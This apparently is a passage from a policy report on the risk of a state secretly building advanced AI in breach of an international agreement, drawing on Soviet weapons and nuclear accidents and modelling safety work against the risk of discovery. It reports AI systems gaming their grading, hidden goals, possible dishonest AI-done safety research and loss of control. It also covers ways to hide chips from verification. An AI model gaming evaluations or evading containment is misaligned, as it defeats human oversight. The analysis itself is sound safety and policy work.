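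A better reason to expect a low r is that today's alignment methods might keep working. Developers train models to follow instructions, and the models usually do. If each generation is only a little more capable than the last, developers can find its failures while they can still fix them, and can use models they already trust to help check new ones. Some evidence also supports this view. Google reported that Gemini 4 Argon did not sabotage safety monitoring in tests designed to elicit sabotage, though it occasionally tried to game its grading during training.

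However, a system that knows what people want may pass the same tests as one that also cares. Miles Brundage, in another chapter of the Perry World House volume, observes that it is becoming easier to build systems that know what people want, but harder to make sure they care. Some writers expect a sufficiently intelligent system to discover sound moral values for itself. Rendall and colleagues similarly object that the system might recognize those values and still choose not to act on them.

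The optimistic case also assumes that developers take small steps and check each one. A project racing to avoid discovery has a strong incentive not to work this way. Present methods might therefore be good enough for a patient developer but not for a hurried one.

### A defensible range

A range of about 5 to 50 percent is defensible for a hurried project, before any adjustment for secrecy. This range is a judgment, not a statistical interval. The lower end matches the 2023 survey's median for extinction or disempowerment and the 2026 panel's estimate for 2050 under rapid progress. The upper end matches Irving's estimate and is well above most survey medians, to allow for haste and because r assumes the system already exists.

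A figure below 5 percent requires a reason to think that control will hold in systems much stronger than today's, even when developers are short of time, and the record so far doesn't provide one. Figures above 50 percent are harder to dismiss. Rendall and colleagues do not give a probability, but Hendrycks and colleagues consider loss of control the default if AI takes over AI research at full speed, and one of the models described earlier uses 75 percent for development at full speed. Those estimates could be right for the fastest projects, but applying them to hurried projects in general requires confidence that methods which mostly work on current models will usually fail on later ones, which nobody has yet been able to test.

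The estimates vary enough to change the prediction for many governments. In the worked example, with a rival that complies, the harm ratio needed for deterrence falls from 11 at a 5 percent risk to 2 at a 20 percent risk. A 50 percent risk deters almost any state that would mind losing control at all. Tkeshelashvili and colleagues argue that even a 5 percent chance of the worst case should make loss of control a national security priority. But a government could accept that argument, spend heavily on safety and still go ahead with the project.

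Surveys could narrow the range by asking directly about r, the probability that a state would lose control of such a system if it built it in a hurry. Experiments could help more. Researchers can train models to have hidden goals and measure how often independent auditors find them. The upper half of the range would become hard to defend if auditors kept succeeding as the models became more capable than the tools used to check them, and the lower half would become hard to defend if the auditors' success rate fell with each generation of models. A reliable way to identify a system's goals from its internal workings would help even more, because developers would no longer have to infer those goals from behavior that the system might be adapting to the test.

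## What secrecy did to safety in past state programs

The 5 to 50 percent range for the risk of losing control does not account for secrecy. Evidence on how secrecy affects a project's safety has to come from older state programs, most of them nuclear or biological.

Secrecy could make a dangerous project less safe in at least five ways:

- **Few reviewers.** Every extra expert who checks a design might find a fault in it, but might also leak. A secret project therefore tends to use fewer of them.
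- **Warnings that don't reach operators.** Secret programs rely on compartmentalization, which means giving each worker only the information needed for his or her own task. Whoever decides what an operator needs to know may leave out the one fact that would have prevented an accident.
- **Hidden accidents.** People who run similar equipment elsewhere can't learn from a failure they never hear about.
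- **Dissenters with nowhere to go.** An engineer whose managers ignore a warning can't take it to a newspaper or a legislature without breaking the law.
- **Deadlines set by fear of exposure.** A project that expects discovery may skip tests in order to finish first.

Haste and bad management can cause similar problems in open programs, so it is useful to ask in each case whether the same thing would probably have happened without secrecy.

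### The Soviet biological weapons program

The closest precedent for a covert AI project is the Soviet biological weapons program. It was large, secret and illegal, and it accidentally killed Soviet citizens.

The Soviet Union signed the Biological Weapons Convention, which bans developing or possessing such weapons, in April 1972. Its leaders had already decided to expand their own program, a decision that *The Soviet Biological Weapons Program and Its Legacy in Today's Russia* (Zilinskas, 2016) dates to between 1969 and 1971. A secret order in 1971 created Biopreparat, a supposedly civilian organization that would use genetic engineering to develop weapons. *Bioweapons from Russia*, in Issues in Science and Technology, reports that the program came to include five military sites and nearly 50 other institutes and factories.

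The official documents are still secret, so Zilinskas relies mainly on interviews with former weapons scientists, who had no access to high-level decisions. His reconstruction suggests that secrecy protected the plan from its critics. Some senior officers saw no need for biological weapons in a country with a growing nuclear arsenal. The plan's supporters probably replied that the United States, which had publicly renounced biological weapons in 1969, was still developing them in secret. This was false, but few officers had the information to dispute it. The program was even more secret than the nuclear one because it was about to become illegal, and probably only a few people on the General Staff knew about it.

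Accidents had begun decades earlier. In 1937 Abram Berlin, deputy director of the main institute, infected himself with plague while working on a vaccine and then traveled to Moscow to report on his progress. He infected two people there, and all three died. The government moved the institute to an island in a lake about 350 kilometers from the capital. In the early 1970s, smallpox virus drifted from an open-air weapons test in the Aral Sea to a research ship. Zilinskas reports that a scientist on board caught the disease and gave it to 11 other people, five of whom died. (An earlier study that he helped to edit counted ten cases and three deaths.)

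The worst known accident happened in Sverdlovsk, now called Yekaterinburg, a Soviet city of 1.2 million people. A military institute there, in an area known as Compound 19, produced anthrax for weapons. On April 2, 1979, spores escaped from the compound and drifted south. Meselson, Guillemin and colleagues (1994), in *The Sverdlovsk Anthrax Outbreak of 1979*, identified 66 people who died and 11 who survived. Most had been in a strip about 4 kilometers long that ran downwind from the compound to the southern edge of the city. Livestock died in villages up to 50 kilometers farther along the same line. The dead included five residents of Compound 19 and five residents of a neighboring army base.

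Meselson and colleagues estimate that the released spores weighed between a few milligrams and nearly a gram. The National Interest's *Anthrax Killed Dozens in Russia in 1979 (Thanks to a Secret Bioweapon)* puts the plant's annual output at several tons, so a far larger release was possible.

The military did not tell even the local health authorities what had happened. Scientific American's *Time to Worry about Anthrax Again* suggests that those authorities might have saved more lives if they had known. The dates Meselson and colleagues collected support this. Laboratory tests confirmed anthrax on April 11, nine days after the release. At least 14 people had died by then, and at least 48 died on that day or later. One victim fell ill about six weeks after inhaling the spores. Many of the people who later died were therefore still healthy when antibiotics might have protected them.

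Officials blamed contaminated meat. Medical teams gave preventive antibiotics to patients' households, which made sense if families had eaten the same infected meat. If the teams had known that the spores were airborne, they could have treated everyone who had been downwind. They vaccinated about 47,000 people in the worst-affected district, but not until mid-April.

The cause of the release is still uncertain. Ken Alibek, a former senior official of Biopreparat, later said that a technician had removed a clogged filter and left a note to replace it, but nobody did. His date for this, March 30, does not fit the evidence, because several victims were army reservists who first came to the area on April 2, when the wind could have carried the anthrax to the victims. If Alibek is right about the filter, the cause was a maintenance mistake that could happen in any factory. But secrecy prevented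 the people of Sverdlovsk from objecting to an anthrax factory in their city.

The program continued after the government closed the production plant and moved its work to Stepnogorsk in Kazakhstan. The first reports to reach the West, which described thousands of deaths, appeared in October 1979 in a Russian-language newspaper in Frankfurt, according to the National Security Archive, a research group in Washington. The KGB, the Soviet security service, confiscated the hospital records. When Soviet physicians presented the meat story in the United States in 1988, Meselson and several of his future co-authors found it plausible but wanted more evidence.

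Soviet officials kept up the cover story even after Vladimir Pasechnik, the director of a Biopreparat institute, defected and began describing the program to the British in October 1989. *Cracking open the Soviet biological weapons system, 1990* (Hoffman, 2010) draws on internal Kremlin documents from the months that followed. When the Foreign Ministry proposed telling the West that the Sverdlovsk accident was under investigation, the defense minister replied that there had been no accident at the compound, and the ministry backed down. In May 1990 the Politburo member responsible for military industry sent Mikhail Gorbachev, the Soviet leader, a highly selective account of the program. Hoffman concludes that officials were lying to one another as well as to the world. A leader who depended on such reports could not have judged accurately how dangerous the program was to his own country.

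President Boris Yeltsin ordered an end to the program in 1992, after it had violated the treaty for about two decades. Arms Control Today (2005) reported that the US State Department was still accusing Russia of maintaining an offensive program. NTI's *Russia Biological Overview* describes considerable uncertainty about how much of the old program Russia has dismantled.

### Chernobyl

Chernobyl is a weaker test of secrecy because it was a civilian power station whose existence was not secret. But the ministry that designed its reactors also made the Soviet Union's nuclear weapons, and officials hid the design's faults from the public.

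The most authoritative account is *The Chernobyl Accident* (1992), in which advisers to the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) revised their own first report and reprinted the findings of a Soviet commission. *The Chernobyl Accident* describes two serious faults in the reactor, a type called the RBMK. In some conditions, boiling in the core sped up the nuclear reaction, which caused more boiling. The other fault was in the control rods, which operators lowered into the core to slow the reaction. Each rod had a length of graphite below the part that absorbed neutrons (the particles that keep the reaction going). When a fully raised rod began to descend, the graphite pushed aside water, which absorbs more neutrons than graphite does, so the reaction in the lower core briefly sped up. An emergency shutdown could therefore increase the reactor's power at first.

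During a test on April 26, 1986, operators at Chernobyl's Unit 4 had raised almost all the control rods when they pressed the shutdown button. The power surged and destroyed the reactor. Two workers died that night, and 28 more died of radiation sickness within four months. Estimates of eventual cancer deaths run into the thousands.

There had been warnings about both faults. On November 30, 1975, an accident at the Leningrad power station damaged the first RBMK reactor and released radioactivity. Officials blamed a badly made fuel channel, but a commission of the weapons ministry understood that the design was at fault, and in 1976 it recommended work on a faster emergency shutdown system. Its recommendations were not carried out, and nobody told the people who ran the other RBMK plants the real cause of the accident.

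Those plants did receive a new rule requiring operators to shut the reactor down if the control rods still in the core amounted to fewer than 15 fully inserted ones. According to Nuclear Engineering International, staff at Chernobyl and elsewhere thought the rule was meant to help them spread power evenly through the core. They did not know that an emergency shutdown might fail if they broke it. The Chernobyl operators broke the rule during the test, and the control room instruments did not clearly show this.

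The second warning spread further. In late 1983, engineers starting up RBMK reactors at Ignalina in Lithuania and at Chernobyl's Unit 4 found that lowering the control rods could briefly speed up the reaction. The Kurchatov Institute, which oversaw the science behind the reactor, wrote in December that it seemed likely that "a more thorough analysis will reveal other dangerous situations." Early in 1984 the chief designer told every RBMK plant that it intended to limit the number of rods that operators could raise fully, but it never imposed the limit. Many people apparently believed that the dangerous conditions would never arise.

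The designers knew about the problem, so secrecy cannot explain why they failed to act. The IAEA's advisers blame poor safety analysis, pressure to produce electricity and a regulator with too little independence. Until 1984 the committee that supervised nuclear safety was part of the ministry responsible for the reactor's design.

An open nuclear industry had made a similar mistake. In September 1977 a relief valve stuck open at the Davis-Besse power station in Ohio, and the operators misread their instruments and cut off emergency cooling too early. Engineers at the reactor's designer urged the company to warn its other customers, but it had not done so by March 1979, when much the same thing happened at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania and this time part of the core melted.

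A US presidential commission published its findings on Three Mile Island within seven months, and power companies set up an institute to share reports of failures. After Chernobyl, Soviet officials told the IAEA that the operators had caused the disaster by breaking rules, and did not mention the fault in the control rods. Western analysts proposed the fault themselves, and Soviet experts first acknowledged it in 1987.

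The Soviet designers announced their main technical remedies less than six weeks after the Chernobyl disaster. They could do so because engineers had proposed many of the changes years earlier. Officials had been able to hide the causes of the Leningrad accident and leave the design largely as it was, but Chernobyl was too large to hide.

Secrecy may also have given the designers false confidence. Representatives of the reactor's scientific managers said in 1990 that many years of "accident free operation of military reactors" had convinced people that correct instructions were enough to guarantee safety. But Soviet military reactors had had fatal accidents, including a coolant leak on the submarine K-19 in July 1961, after which eight sailors died of radiation exposure within weeks. If reactor specialists believed there had been no accidents, secrecy had hidden the evidence even from people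 who needed it for their work.

### Mayak and Oak Ridge

The Mayak complex in the Ural Mountains made plutonium for Soviet nuclear weapons. On September 29, 1957, the cooling system failed in a tank of liquid radioactive waste. The waste heated up and dried out until its chemicals exploded, and the wind carried radioactive material about 300 kilometers. Soviet authorities evacuated about 1,100 people from the nearest villages in the first ten days, and eventually more than 10,000 in total. They told most of them little or nothing about the reason. The records show no deaths from the explosion itself, and the number of later deaths from radiation is uncertain.

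Haste probably did more than secrecy to cause this accident. Mayak's managers were under intense pressure to produce plutonium, and waste was a low priority. From 1949 they poured much of it into the Techa River, which villages downstream used for drinking water. By 1957 they were storing the most dangerous waste in tanks, but radiation made the cooling equipment and instruments hard to inspect and repair. An open program under the same pressure might have built the same tanks, although people who knew what was in the river would surely have protested sooner.

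Secrecy had a clearer effect after the explosion. The Soviet government did not acknowledge it until 1989, thirteen years after Zhores Medvedev, an exiled Soviet biologist, described it in a British magazine. American intelligence had reports of the explosion within a few years but kept them classified, even though the United States was also storing radioactive waste from its plutonium plants in large tanks. Engineers and local residents in both countries therefore knew less than their governments did about the dangers of such tanks.

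At Oak Ridge in Tennessee, which enriched the uranium for the Hiroshima bomb, secrecy created a physical hazard because most of the workers did not know what they were making. Enriched uranium can start a chain reaction if enough of it is in one place, and the burst of radiation can kill anyone nearby. Water makes a chain reaction much easier to start. It slows the neutrons, and slow neutrons are better at splitting uranium atoms, so a quantity that is safe as dry metal may be deadly in solution.

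The physicist Richard Feynman, who worked on the design of the bomb at Los Alamos, described what happened next in a talk about thirty years later. His colleague Emilio Segrè visited Oak Ridge and saw workers handling large containers of uranium solution. Army officers at the plant knew roughly how much uranium a bomb needed and thought smaller amounts were harmless, because nobody had told them about the effect of water. Robert Oppenheimer, who ran Los Alamos, sent Feynman to explain, and told him to say that Los Alamos could not accept responsibility for the plant's safety unless the people working there understood how the danger arose. The army agreed to let Feynman tell them, and engineers changed how the plant stored and processed uranium.

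Feynman was a gifted storyteller and may have embellished some details over the years. But the basic hazard was real, and it came directly from a decision about who needed to know what. An open project would have had little reason to hide the effect of water from its own plant managers. The hazard was easy to remove once someone with enough authority insisted.

Understanding the danger did not eliminate it. In June 1958, more than a decade after staff at Oak Ridge learned of the problem, uranium solution leaked into a drum there and started a chain reaction. Eight workers received significant doses of radiation, though none died soon afterward.

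### A secret program with a good record

The US Navy's nuclear reactor program suggests that secrecy alone does not make a technology dangerous. The Navy has kept its reactor designs secret since the late 1940s, and it reports that its ships have traveled more than 170 million miles on nuclear power without a reactor accident. This is the Navy's own claim, but a large release of radiation in a foreign port would have been difficult to hide. The Navy did lose two nuclear submarines, the Thresher in 1963 and the Scorpion in 1968, with 228 people on board. Investigators did not conclude that a reactor accident sank either of them, though the Thresher's reactor probably shut down as the submarine flooded, which left it without the power to reach the surface.

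The Soviet Navy kept its reactors at least as secret and had a much worse record. When the submarine K-19 lost its reactor coolant in 1961, it had no backup cooling system, and crew members had to improvise one inside the reactor compartment. In August 1985, workers refueling the submarine K-431 near Vladivostok accidentally raised its control rods while lifting the reactor lid, causing an explosion that killed ten people.

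Much of the difference between the two navies lay in how they managed safety. Admiral Hyman Rickover, who ran the American program for more than three decades, controlled both reactor design and operator training. He stationed engineers at shipyards and laboratories who reported directly to him, so local managers could not easily suppress bad news. Although Rickover was also in a hurry, his team built and ran a full-size prototype on land in Idaho before the first nuclear submarine, the Nautilus, went to sea in 1955. Civilian experts from outside the Navy, who had security clearances, also reviewed the reactor designs.

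Rickover's program shows that people can check a secret design thoroughly if the reviewers have clearances and their objections carry weight. Unlike Biopreparat, though, the program itself was public knowledge, and only the technical details were secret. Congress questioned Rickover in public and funded the work openly. Foreign governments could refuse to admit his ships if they doubted that the reactors were safe, which gave the Navy a strong reason to protect its safety record. A project that has to hide its existence could copy Rickover's use of prototypes and his reporting lines, but it would find outside reviewers much harder to use and would not face the same pressure from Congress or foreign governments.

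### How far to trust these examples

Historians and investigators study disasters much more closely than programs that ran safely. A secret program that operated without accidents for thirty years and then closed may have left almost no records, so a list of famous cases will make secrecy look more dangerous than it was. But the Soviet government hid the causes of the Sverdlovsk and Mayak accidents for more than a decade, and other accidents may still be unknown, which would make secrecy look safer than it was. No one can calculate from such cases how much secrecy raises the accident rate.

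Comparing a secret accident with an open one of the same kind is more informative. In 1978, smallpox virus apparently escaped from a university laboratory in Birmingham, England, and infected Janet Parker, a photographer who worked in the same building. Within days of her diagnosis, health officials began quarantining and vaccinating hundreds of people who might have caught the disease from her. Parker died, but her mother was the only other person infected, and she survived. The government published a critical report on the laboratory, and over the next few years other countries destroyed or gave up their samples until only two laboratories in the world officially held the virus.

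Openness helped doctors contain the Birmingham outbreak and gave other laboratories a reason to change, though it did not prevent the accident. The comparison with Sverdlovsk is rough because smallpox spreads from person to person, which left time to protect people after the first case. The victims in Sverdlovsk had all inhaled the spores before anyone fell ill. Even so, doctors there could have benefited from knowing about the anthrax during the nine days before the laboratory confirmed it.

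### Which harms come from secrecy

The clearest harm from secrecy was that it kept information from people who could have used it. Because of it, managers at Oak Ridge did not know the effect of water, operators at Chernobyl did not know what had happened at Leningrad, and doctors in Sverdlovsk did not know what was in the air. Secrecy also left Soviet weapons scientists with few ways to object. Pasechnik could tell outsiders about the program only by defecting. Open organizations also lose warnings, as happened at Three Mile Island, but outsiders are more likely to find out afterward and force a change.

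Secrecy is a less convincing explanation for the failures that started the accidents. Production pressure and neglect can account for the failed cooling at Mayak, and perhaps for the missing filter at Sverdlovsk. The RBMK's designers knew about the fault in its control rods and did not correct it. So it would be wrong to assume that a covert project must have bad engineers or careless managers.

Secrecy's effect on safety review depends partly on management. Secrecy means fewer people can check a design, but the American naval program had enough qualified reviewers and listened to them. The Soviet regulator had access to secret information and still approved a reactor that violated the country's own safety rules.

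Secrecy harms safety mainly by preventing people from learning from accidents. This matters even for a project whose first serious accident could be its last, because small accidents often come first. Soviet engineers had more than ten years between the accident at Leningrad and the one at Chernobyl to correct the RBMK reactor, and concealment contributed to their failure to do so.

None of these cases supports the idea that fear of exposure creates dangerous deadlines. Mayak hurried because Soviet leaders wanted nuclear weapons quickly. The Soviet biological program had the strongest reason to fear discovery, yet it ran for about twenty years without any obvious rush to finish. But it was building up an arsenal, and no amount of success would have made discovery harmless. A hidden AI project that expected to win a decisive advantage would have a reason to rush, because discovery would no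 longer threaten it once it had that advantage. The Soviet program's slow pace is therefore little evidence that such an AI project would also move slowly.

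## How much haste and secrecy would add to the risk of a hidden AI project

Secrecy would deprive a covert AI project of some warnings, as it did the older secret programs, and fear of discovery would give its leaders a reason to hurry. The added risk depends on what the project gives up to stay hidden and how long its leaders dare to spend on safety.

### What concealment takes away

Much of what AI companies know about their models' faults comes from outsiders. Independent evaluators such as METR investigate the models, and millions of users try things that no tester thought of. A covert project could give security clearances to a few evaluators, as the US Navy did with its reactor experts, but it could not release its system to the public. The system's first large and varied use might therefore be the operation the state built it for.

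The project's developers could still read what companies publish about failures in their AI systems. But if the agreement works, nobody else is running systems beyond the capability limit, so no published report would cover failures in such systems. The developers would have to recognize new kinds of failure by themselves.

A hidden project would also find it harder to hire. In *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research*, Scher (2026) estimates that thousands or tens of thousands of people matter to frontier development, few enough for inspectors to interview and for intelligence services to watch. He proposes asylum for whistleblowers' families and rewards for whistleblowers, modeled on an American financial regulator's program that has paid out more than $2 billion since 2010. He also suggests sting operations, in which investigators pretend to recruit for a covert project and see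 who accepts.

A state facing such measures would choose staff for loyalty as well as skill. The researchers most worried about losing control of the AI would be the riskiest to hire, because they would have the strongest reason to report the project. Screening out people who might talk could therefore remove those most likely to object.

*Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project* (2025) recommends that a government project have emergency reporting channels, formal procedures for dissent and stronger protection for whistleblowers. The first two could work inside a secret project. Whistleblower protection would help much less there, because an employee could complain only to people who already knew about the project and wanted it to continue.

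### How many chips could escape monitoring

A covert project would also be short of computing power, and testing a system for safety uses the same chips as making it more capable. A researcher on the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) team that drafted the agreement described earlier guesses that 10,000 to 500,000 H100-equivalents would escape monitoring. (An H100-equivalent is the computing power of one Nvidia H100 chip.) States might hide chips before the agreement began, or modify large numbers of gaming chips.

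Newer estimates point to a similar share of the world's chips. *How to Catch a GPU* (2026) starts from a count of 20.2 million frontier AI chips, of which researchers have traced 15.7 million to the companies that own them. Koopmanschap and Barten, who wrote the paper, think further work could trace much of the rest, leaving about a million untraced. That is a rough upper limit on the largest hidden cluster, which would be smaller if, as is probable, those chips have many owners.

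The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, considers a more determined effort in its scenario Plan A, in which the United States and China agree to limit AI in the late 2020s. In the discussion of *Additional research for Plan A*, a reader quotes the group's estimate that a Chinese effort starting a year before the deal could divert between 0.1 and 1.4 percent of the world's AI computing power without giving the United States unambiguous evidence. The median was about 1.5 million H100-equivalents, three times the top of the MIRI researcher's range. That is still under 1 percent of the world's AI computing power, because the scenario assumes roughly ten times as many chips as today. The estimate leaves out the chance that someone finds the project later.

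Smuggling offers a check on these guesses. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimates that smugglers had moved 660,000 H100-equivalents into China in violation of American export controls by the end of 2025 (90 percent interval 290,000 to 1.6 million). The median estimate is about 3 percent of the world's stock. This shows that chips can disappear from the legal market in very large numbers when controls are weak. But the smugglers sold to many buyers, while a covert project would need to bring its chips together or connect them.

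A large site is hard to disguise. According to Koopmanschap and Barten, 10,000 H100-equivalents draw about 10 megawatts and need cooling towers or large chillers that look out of place on such a small building. One program for finding data centers in satellite images detected every site above 10 megawatts in its sample and missed all four below that size. A site with 1,000 H100-equivalents can use the same kind of chillers as a hospital or hotel, and one with 100 fits in a shipping container. Those figures assume that nobody is trying to hide the site. Koopmanschap and Barten cannot rule out that deliberate concealment could hide sites with 10,000 to 100,000 H100-equivalents.

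A state could try to hide a large data center in several ways. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* estimates that 100,000 H100 chips need about 130 megawatts. Reactors on some aircraft carriers can produce that much, so a state might generate the power in secret. *Could Underwater Data Centers Pose a Risk to AI Treaty Verification?* (2026) concludes that a data center of that size could work under the sea, though large training runs currently need frequent hands-on repairs, which are extremely difficult underwater.

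The state could also scatter its chips over many small sites. MIRI's *Catching illicit distributed training operations during an AI pause* (2026) calculates that this would take tens of thousands of sites, with technicians visiting each one. Any of those technicians might report the project.

Even the low end of these estimates is enough to break the draft agreement. Epoch AI's *How big could an AI Manhattan Project get?* calculates that an open American national project could gather about 27 million H100-equivalents and perform 3 × 10²⁹ operations in 100 days. At the same rate, 10,000 hidden chips would pass the agreement's limit of 10²⁴ operations in about a day. But if the national project gave just 1 percent of its chips to safety work, that would be 270,000 chips, which may be more than a covert project would have in total.

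A fixed stock of chips can do more over time if algorithms improve. If they improved as fast as RAND, an American research organization, reports they did for language models from 2012 to 2023, 100,000 chips could do after two years what 800,000 could do at the start. An agreement that bans capability research would slow this progress. Scher guesses that worldwide effort on such research would fall to 1 to 10 percent of its previous level. The covert project would then have to make most of the improvements itself, while its chips wore out and became hard to replace.

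### Why it might be safer than an open race

A covert project would have a lot of safety work to draw on. Scher and colleagues would restrict research that makes AI more capable or makes the agreement harder to verify, so other safety research could continue in public. A project that began five years into the agreement could use everything published in that time. But researchers would have tested the published methods only on systems within the limit, and the methods might fail on a stronger one.

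Some precautions against discovery would also help to contain the AI. A hidden site has good reason to avoid outside network connections and to search people for storage devices as they leave. *Introducing Plan A* (2026) describes very similar measures for keeping a dangerous AI inside licensed data centers. In those centers, AI systems from other companies and countries also watch everything the AI does, a protection that a covert project would lack. According to *Introducing Plan A*, these measures would not contain a true superintelligence, so the plan delays building one.

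With fewer chips, the project might build a smaller system or run fewer copies of it, and people could watch it more closely. But r is the risk for a project that has reached its goal, and a system too small to escape its developers' control may also be too small to defeat another great power. In that case, its size would lower the chance of success without lowering r.

AI could do some of the safety research. This would suit a covert project, since Scher notes that AI systems are much harder to detect than human researchers, and offers of asylum for their families could not induce them to expose the project. But the project would still need a way to tell whether the research was honest, and it would have few human experts to check it. The research would also use chips that the project could otherwise use to make its system more capable.

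A hidden project's largest advantage is that it has no competitor, because its rivals are keeping the agreement. It can spend a year on tests if nobody finds it, so the pressure to hurry depends on how good the monitoring is.

### Safety work against the risk of discovery

The following model is an original illustration of that pressure. The break-even formula treated the risk of losing control as fixed, but here the state can lower it by waiting. Suppose the project has built a system powerful enough to give it a decisive advantage and must decide how long to work on safety before using it. Four quantities affect the decision:

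- h is the rate of discovery per year. The chance that nobody has found the project after t years is e^(−ht).
- r0 is the risk of losing control if the state uses the system immediately.
- λ is the speed at which safety work reduces the risk. After t years, the risk is r(t) = r0·e^(−λt).
- L is the harm ratio, as before.

Discovery ends the project and costs the state nothing more. The value of a plan to wait t years is therefore:

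Value = e^(−ht)[1 − r(t)(1 + L)]

Waiting a little longer puts the whole value of the project at risk, at a cost of h[1 − r(1 + L)] per year. It also makes the system safer, which is worth λr(1 + L) per year. The state does best to stop waiting when the cost and the benefit are equal, which gives:

Chosen risk = h / [(1 + L)(h + λ)]

Suppose the initial risk is 50 percent, the top of the range for hurried projects, and the harm ratio is 1. Let λ be 0.5, so the risk halves about every 17 months.

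| Discovery rate (h) | Chance of discovery within a year | Years of safety work | Chosen risk | Value of project |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 5% | 4.8 | 5% | 0.72 |
| 0.3 | 26% | 2.0 | 19% | 0.35 |
| 1 | 63% | 0.8 | 33% | 0.15 |

Better monitoring makes cheating less attractive, but it also makes any project that still goes ahead more dangerous, because the state has less time for safety work before it expects to be discovered. A state that expects to stay hidden for decades can spend nearly five years on safety work, while one that expects discovery within about a year uses its system after ten months and accepts a one-in-three chance of losing control.

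Safety researchers discuss similar periods for open development. Greenblatt (2025), in *Plans A, B, C, and D for misalignment risk*, describes ten years of extensive safety work under strong international cooperation, one to three years if the US government secures a lead, and two to nine months if a leading company has to rely on its own lead. A closely watched covert project would have only slightly more time than that company, and probably far fewer people.

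Nobody knows the rate of discovery, but two cases give a rough idea. The Soviet biological program ran for about 18 years before a defector exposed it, which fits a rate near 0.05 per year. Epoch AI assumes, very uncertainly, that about a quarter of chip smuggling has been discovered. If those discoveries took one to two years, the rate would be between about 0.14 and 0.29 per year. A government could hide chips more carefully than smugglers do, but the other parties to an agreement would also search much harder.

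A penalty for discovery makes the project hurry more, because each extra month of safety work risks a larger loss. A penalty of K multiplies the chosen risk by 1 + K, up to the initial risk. At a discovery rate of 0.3, a penalty of 0.2 raises the chosen risk from 19 to 22.5 percent and lowers the project's value from 0.35 to 0.26.

The same formula applies to an open race if h is the rate at which a rival finishes first and K is the cost of losing the race. If h is 0.5 a year and losing is as bad as winning is good, the state chooses a 50 percent risk of losing control, which means doing no safety work. A state running a covert project with a discovery rate of 0.3 a year would be much more careful. By this measure, secretly cheating on an agreement that others keep could be safer than racing openly.

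In the model, fear of losing control also only delays a state unless discovery carries a penalty, which weakens the argument for restraint. Without a penalty, the project's value is always above 0, because the state can keep working until the risk is low enough. At a discovery rate of 0.3, leaders with a harm ratio of 10 would work on safety for 5.4 years and accept a 3 percent risk, and the project would still be worth 0.12 to them. Adding a penalty of 0.2 lowers that value to −0.03, so they comply. The same penalty does not deter leaders with a harm ratio of 1. Danger can therefore deter a patient state by forcing it to stay hidden for longer, provided that discovery carries a penalty.

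### Which assumptions matter most

The risk the state chooses depends on the ratio of the discovery rate to λ, the rate of safety progress, so doubling the discovery rate has the same effect as halving λ. Suppose each person who knows about the project has a one-in-a-thousand chance of exposing it each year. With a staff of 300, the discovery rate is about 0.3 per year, and hiring 100 more safety researchers raises it to about 0.4. The state gains from hiring them only if they speed up safety progress by more than a third.

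Concealment probably also slows safety progress by taking away evaluators, users and chips. If it cuts the rate of safety progress, λ, from 0.5 to 0.25, the risk the state chooses at a discovery rate of 0.3 rises from 19 to 27 percent. In this example, the fear of discovery adds more risk than the loss of outside help. It raises the risk from 5 to 19 percent when monitoring improves from poor to moderate, and slower safety work adds another 8 percentage points.

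Published methods that lowered the initial risk would not make the project safer unless they also sped up the work that remained. If they halved the initial risk to 25 percent, the state would still accept a 19 percent risk, but would reach that level after seven months instead of two years.

The least certain assumption is that time steadily reduces the danger. If λ is only 0.1, the state accepts a risk of 37.5 percent after almost three years of work. Some of the danger may also remain however long the developers work, for instance because only wide use would reveal certain faults. That would make the argument for restraint much stronger. If concealment leaves a 10 percent risk that no amount of hidden work can remove, leaders with a harm ratio of 10 would comply even without a penalty, because their break-even risk is about 9 percent.

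The risk of discovery would also probably change over time. It may be highest when the state diverts the chips, and a project that got past that point undetected could then work more slowly and safely. But a state that expected lie detection or satellite surveillance to improve would have reason to hurry, so that it could finish while it could still hide the project.

The model starts when the system is ready, but monitoring could also detect the project while the state is still building the system. The next table gives the chance that a project, once begun, ends in loss of control, allowing for the chance that discovery stops it first.

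| Discovery rate (h) | System already built | Two years to build | Ten years to build |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 3.6% | 3.2% | 2.2% |
| 0.3 | 10.4% | 5.7% | 0.5% |
| 1 | 14.8% | 2.0% | Below 0.01% |

If the system already exists, raising the discovery rate from 0.05 to 0.3 nearly triples the danger from each project, so better monitoring makes the world safer only if it also deters about two-thirds of would-be cheaters. If building the system takes ten years, better monitoring reduces the danger even if it deters nobody, because inspectors will probably find the project before the system exists. If building takes two years, moderate monitoring is worse than either weak or strong monitoring.

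The building time depends on how far the capability limit is below the level that would give a state a decisive advantage. *Introducing Plan A* reports the AI Futures Project's calculation that a project with 1.5 percent of the world's chips would need more than a decade to gain that advantage. A limit set just below the dangerous level, or a nearly finished system that the state kept when it signed, would put the project much closer to the first column.

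Finally, the model assumes that discovery stops the project. With the numbers used here, launching has no value on the first day but positive value on every later day, so a state that learned after the first day that inspectors were coming would rather launch its unfinished system than surrender it. Inspectors could prevent this only by arriving without warning or by cutting off the site's power before its leaders could react.

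## Why a state may trust its own AI more than its rival's

Leaders act on an estimate of the loss-of-control risk, though the calculations so far assume they know it. Suppose the leaders of the state in the worked example, with a harm ratio of 10, believe the risk is 5 percent when it is actually 20 percent. They go ahead because they expect cheating to be worth slightly more than complying (0.01 on the scale used earlier), but at the true risk the project's value to them is −0.4.

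Leaders can also overestimate the risk, which may lead them to give up a project that would have succeeded. There are several reasons to expect them to underestimate it more often, though later research has weakened some of the best-known ones.

### Overconfidence

*The World Is More Uncertain Than You Think* (2025) is the largest study of how well security officials judge uncertainty. It covers 1,894 military officers and civilians from more than forty NATO members and partner countries. Each participant estimated the chance that each of 30 to 40 statements about world affairs was true. One statement, for example, was that NATO's members spend more on defense than the rest of the world combined. Statements they considered 90 percent likely were true only 57 percent of the time, and those they considered 10 percent likely were true 32 percent of the time.

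An official who puts the risk of losing control at 10 percent may therefore be far too sure of himself. But overconfidence can also make pessimists too sure that things will go badly. It lowers the perceived risk only among people who already expect things to go well, which probably describes most people who would approve a covert project.

The survey also measured quick intuitions, whereas governments can take months over a decision, though they do not always use the time. *The World Is More Uncertain Than You Think* gives the example of the George W. Bush administration, whose senior members made little systematic effort to assess the long-term risks of invading Iraq. Professional analysts have a mixed record. The same study cites research finding that Canadian intelligence analysts were underconfident across 1,514 forecasts, and that 199 American judgments about nuclear proliferation were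 overconfident at first but later improved. None of this evidence covers Chinese officials.

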